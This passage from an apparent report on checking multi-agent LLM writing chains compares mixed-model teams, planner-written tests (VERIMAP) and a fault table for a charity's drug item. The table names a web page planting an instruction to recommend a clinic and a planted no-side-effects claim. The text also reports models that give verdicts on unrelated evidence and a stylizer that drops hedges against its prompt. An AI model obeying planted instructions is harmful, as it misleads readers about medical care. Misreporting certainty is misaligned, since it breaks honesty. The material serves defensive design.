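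|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 14.8% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.8% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 10.4% | 6.6% |
| Two of each | 11.8% | 7.2% |

The three one-family groups averaged 11.3% without the defence and 7.1% with it. The mixed group almost matched these averages, so mixing helped only by diluting the weakest model with better ones. A builder who knew which model was best would have done better to use six copies of it.

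Claim verification helped more than any other single part of the defence, cutting the mixed group's rate from 11.8% to 8.9%. In a separate cost comparison, the undefended group cost six times as much as one agent and lowered the rate only from 12.6% to 11.8%. Adding verification raised the cost to 7.6 times one agent's and lowered the rate to 9.4%.

Other experiments are more favourable to mixing. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates how many independent agents a debating team is equivalent to as it grows without limit. Mixing raised this ceiling on all three benchmarks, but only from between 1.2 and 1.7 agents for teams from one model family to between 1.8 and 2.9 for teams from three.

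*Think More or Read More?* (2026) gives a formula for such a ceiling. If errors have a correlation of ρ_w within one model and ρ_b between models, a large group of k models is worth

k / (ρ_w + (k − 1)ρ_b)

independent agents. With ρ_w = 0.8 and ρ_b = 0.5, three models are worth 1.67 and one model 1.25. Mixing helps whenever ρ_b is smaller than ρ_w, unless one of the added models tends to point towards the wrong answer.

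*Collective Intelligence with Foundation Models* (2026) reports the largest gain. The accuracy of the reasoning steps was 0.64 when the critic and the model that combined the answers came from other developers, compared with 0.27–0.28 for one-model teams. But a single model working alone scored about 0.49, so more than half of the gain only offset the loss from using a one-model team. The new critic, DeepSeek-R1, may also have been better at judging reasoning. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), by contrast, tried different models in every role for code review, hiring and peer review, and the same weaknesses persisted.

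Mixing models can also cause problems. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), mixed teams had more communication failures than one-model teams, though they failed to recover from errors less often.

### A different model or a better source

A checker from another developer is most useful when it can see all the evidence and the hard part is judging it. Examples include judging whether "reduces" is stronger than "may reduce" and whether an item reads like an advertisement.

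Before paying for a second checker, the charity can test both checkers on 100 faults from its own chain. If each misses 40 and their misses are independent, about 16 faults should get past both. If 35 do, the second checker adds little, even if it comes from a different developer.

A different model can't make up for missing evidence. Suppose the final checker does not receive the trial report and its catch rate falls from 60% to 10%. Then 45 of the 50 faults survive. Adding a second checker that also lacks the report would only reduce that number to 40.5, even if its misses were completely independent of the first checker's. Giving the first checker the report would reduce it to 20.

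Asking one model to play several roles is an even weaker substitute for evidence. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) had a model judge claims as an advocate, a domain expert and a sceptic, using the same material in each role. The advocate's and expert's errors correlated at 0.67 to 0.93 across six datasets. The sceptic's errors were less correlated with the advocate's on some datasets, at as little as 0.29, but the correlation reached 0.98 on one.

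Models sometimes reach a verdict without the right evidence. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the passages relevant to each claim and left only those about other claims, the four systems they tested this way still reached a verdict on 7–14% of the claims. One system, which used the same 9B model in three roles, rejected the claim that a year of veganism saves 365 animals. It cited a passage from an unrelated story about a prank website called React 365. The quotation was genuine, so a check that quotations exist could not catch the mistake.

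The charity's checkers therefore need to be able to return "not enough evidence", and the software should hold any item that gets that verdict. It should also log the passage behind each verdict so that an editor can see whether the passage concerns the right trial.

### Checks that the planner writes

A chain can also have its planner write the checks. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, VERIMAP. Its planner splits a task into subtasks and writes tests for each one, as code or as questions for a model. A cheaper model does each subtask. If its output fails any test, it gets the reason and tries again, up to three times by default. If it still fails, the planner makes a new plan.

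In one example, the system had to find a value of x that never solves

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0,

whatever the value of a. The cheap model proposed 2 and −2. In fact, −2 solves the equation for every a, so only 2 is right. A general-purpose checker saw only the latest step and approved both. VERIMAP's planner had passed on the original expression along with a test in code, which failed −2, and the model then corrected its answer.

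Xu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the planner and GPT-4o mini for the other roles. They tested VERIMAP against GPT-4.1 on its own and against two similar teams of models, one without checks and one whose checker had only each subtask's instructions and context.

| Test | GPT-4.1 alone | Team, no checks | Team, general checks | VERIMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about news articles | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
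| Programming (HumanEval) | 90.2% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| Harder programming | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| School mathematics | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

The team without checks did worse than GPT-4.1 alone on every test, so splitting the work helped only once something checked the parts. Checks written by the planner then added a large further gain in programming and mathematics, where many of them were code that gives the same result every time.

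The news questions are the closest comparison to a writing chain, and on them VERIMAP beat general checks by only 0.6 percentage points. Nearly all of its tests on that task were questions for a model. With OpenAI's o3 as the planner, VERIMAP scored ten points lower than general checks, and with Claude Sonnet 4, 14.4 points lower. With GPT-4.1, wrong results that passed the tests came to 21.2%. If that is a share of all questions, as the other figures suggest, nearly every wrong answer passed.

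VERIMAP generally cost about a tenth of a cent more per task than a single agent. Writing the tests made the planner more expensive, but on programming tasks the tests made checking cheaper, because running code costs less than calling a model. The models are old and prices have changed, though running code should still be cheaper.

An operator can save more by checking selectively. *BudgetVerify* (2026) assigned each financial question no check, a light check or a thorough one. Its accuracy was often close to that of checking every question thoroughly, and it used fewer tokens. The charity might reserve its most thorough check for items about treatments and give a notice about opening hours only a light one.

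Planner-written tests can also repeat the planner's mistakes. In the drug example, the planner could usefully require that 212 be the only number of participants in the draft. But if it wrongly treats the result as "proof", it may also write a test that requires that word. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends heavily on its planner, so something other than the planner has to check the plan.

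### A plan for the drug item

The charity could use four checks. Before the drafter starts, a separate model without tools compares the plan with the trial report. After the drafter, code checks that every number in the draft also appears in the approved plan. After the stylizer, a model compares the rewrite with the draft for changes in certainty. Belem and colleagues found such changes even when the prompt forbade them. Last, a reviewer reads the whole item with the report, the employee's request and the charity's rules.

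The reviewer should get those rules directly from the charity, since constraints can get lost between stages.

Suppose the code catches 90% of the drafter's faults and the certainty check catches half of the stylizer's. With the catch rates used above for the plan check and the final review, the survivors are

20 × 0.2 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.1 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6

if the checks miss faults independently. If they overlap as much as possible, 13 survive. The stylizer accounts for most of the remaining faults in both cases, so a more faithful stylizer would help more than a fifth check.

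A checker that finds a fault should return the text to the stage that introduced it and name the exact conflict, since general warnings did little for the receivers that Gong and colleagues tested. If the checker cannot supply the right wording, Gong and colleagues' break-even rule can help the charity decide whether to delete the claim. The final reviewer may block an item but should not rewrite it, because no later check would cover its changes. Every repaired item goes through the later checks again, and after three failed attempts it goes to an editor. Refusals also go to an editor, never automatically to another model.

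The table assigns each fault to the place where the charity can catch it most cheaply. The final review covers all of them again.

| Fault | Cheapest place to catch it | Evidence the check needs | Who may block or repair | What the log keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof" in the plan | Before the drafter starts | Trial report | Source checker blocks, planner repairs | Both plans and the passage compared |
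| 2,120 adults instead of 212 | Before the stylizer starts | Approved plan | Code blocks, drafter repairs | Both figures, and whether the next draft changed |
| Missing "may" | After the stylizer | Draft, with the report for disputes | Certainty checker blocks, stylizer repairs | Certainty of the report, draft and rewrite |
| "Ask your doctor for it today" | After the stylizer | The charity's rules | Final reviewer blocks, stylizer repairs | The sentence, the rule and the decision |
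| Acceptable parts that add up to an advertisement | After the stylizer | Whole item, request and rules | Final reviewer blocks, editor decides | The full objection and the editor's reason |
| Planted instruction to recommend a clinic | When the web page enters the chain | Known attack patterns, then the employee's request | Entry screen or final reviewer blocks, editor removes | The passage, its web address and its untrusted label |
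| Planted claim of no side effects | Before the drafter starts | The drug regulator's safety information | Source checker blocks, editor resolves the conflict | Both sources, their dates and the decision |
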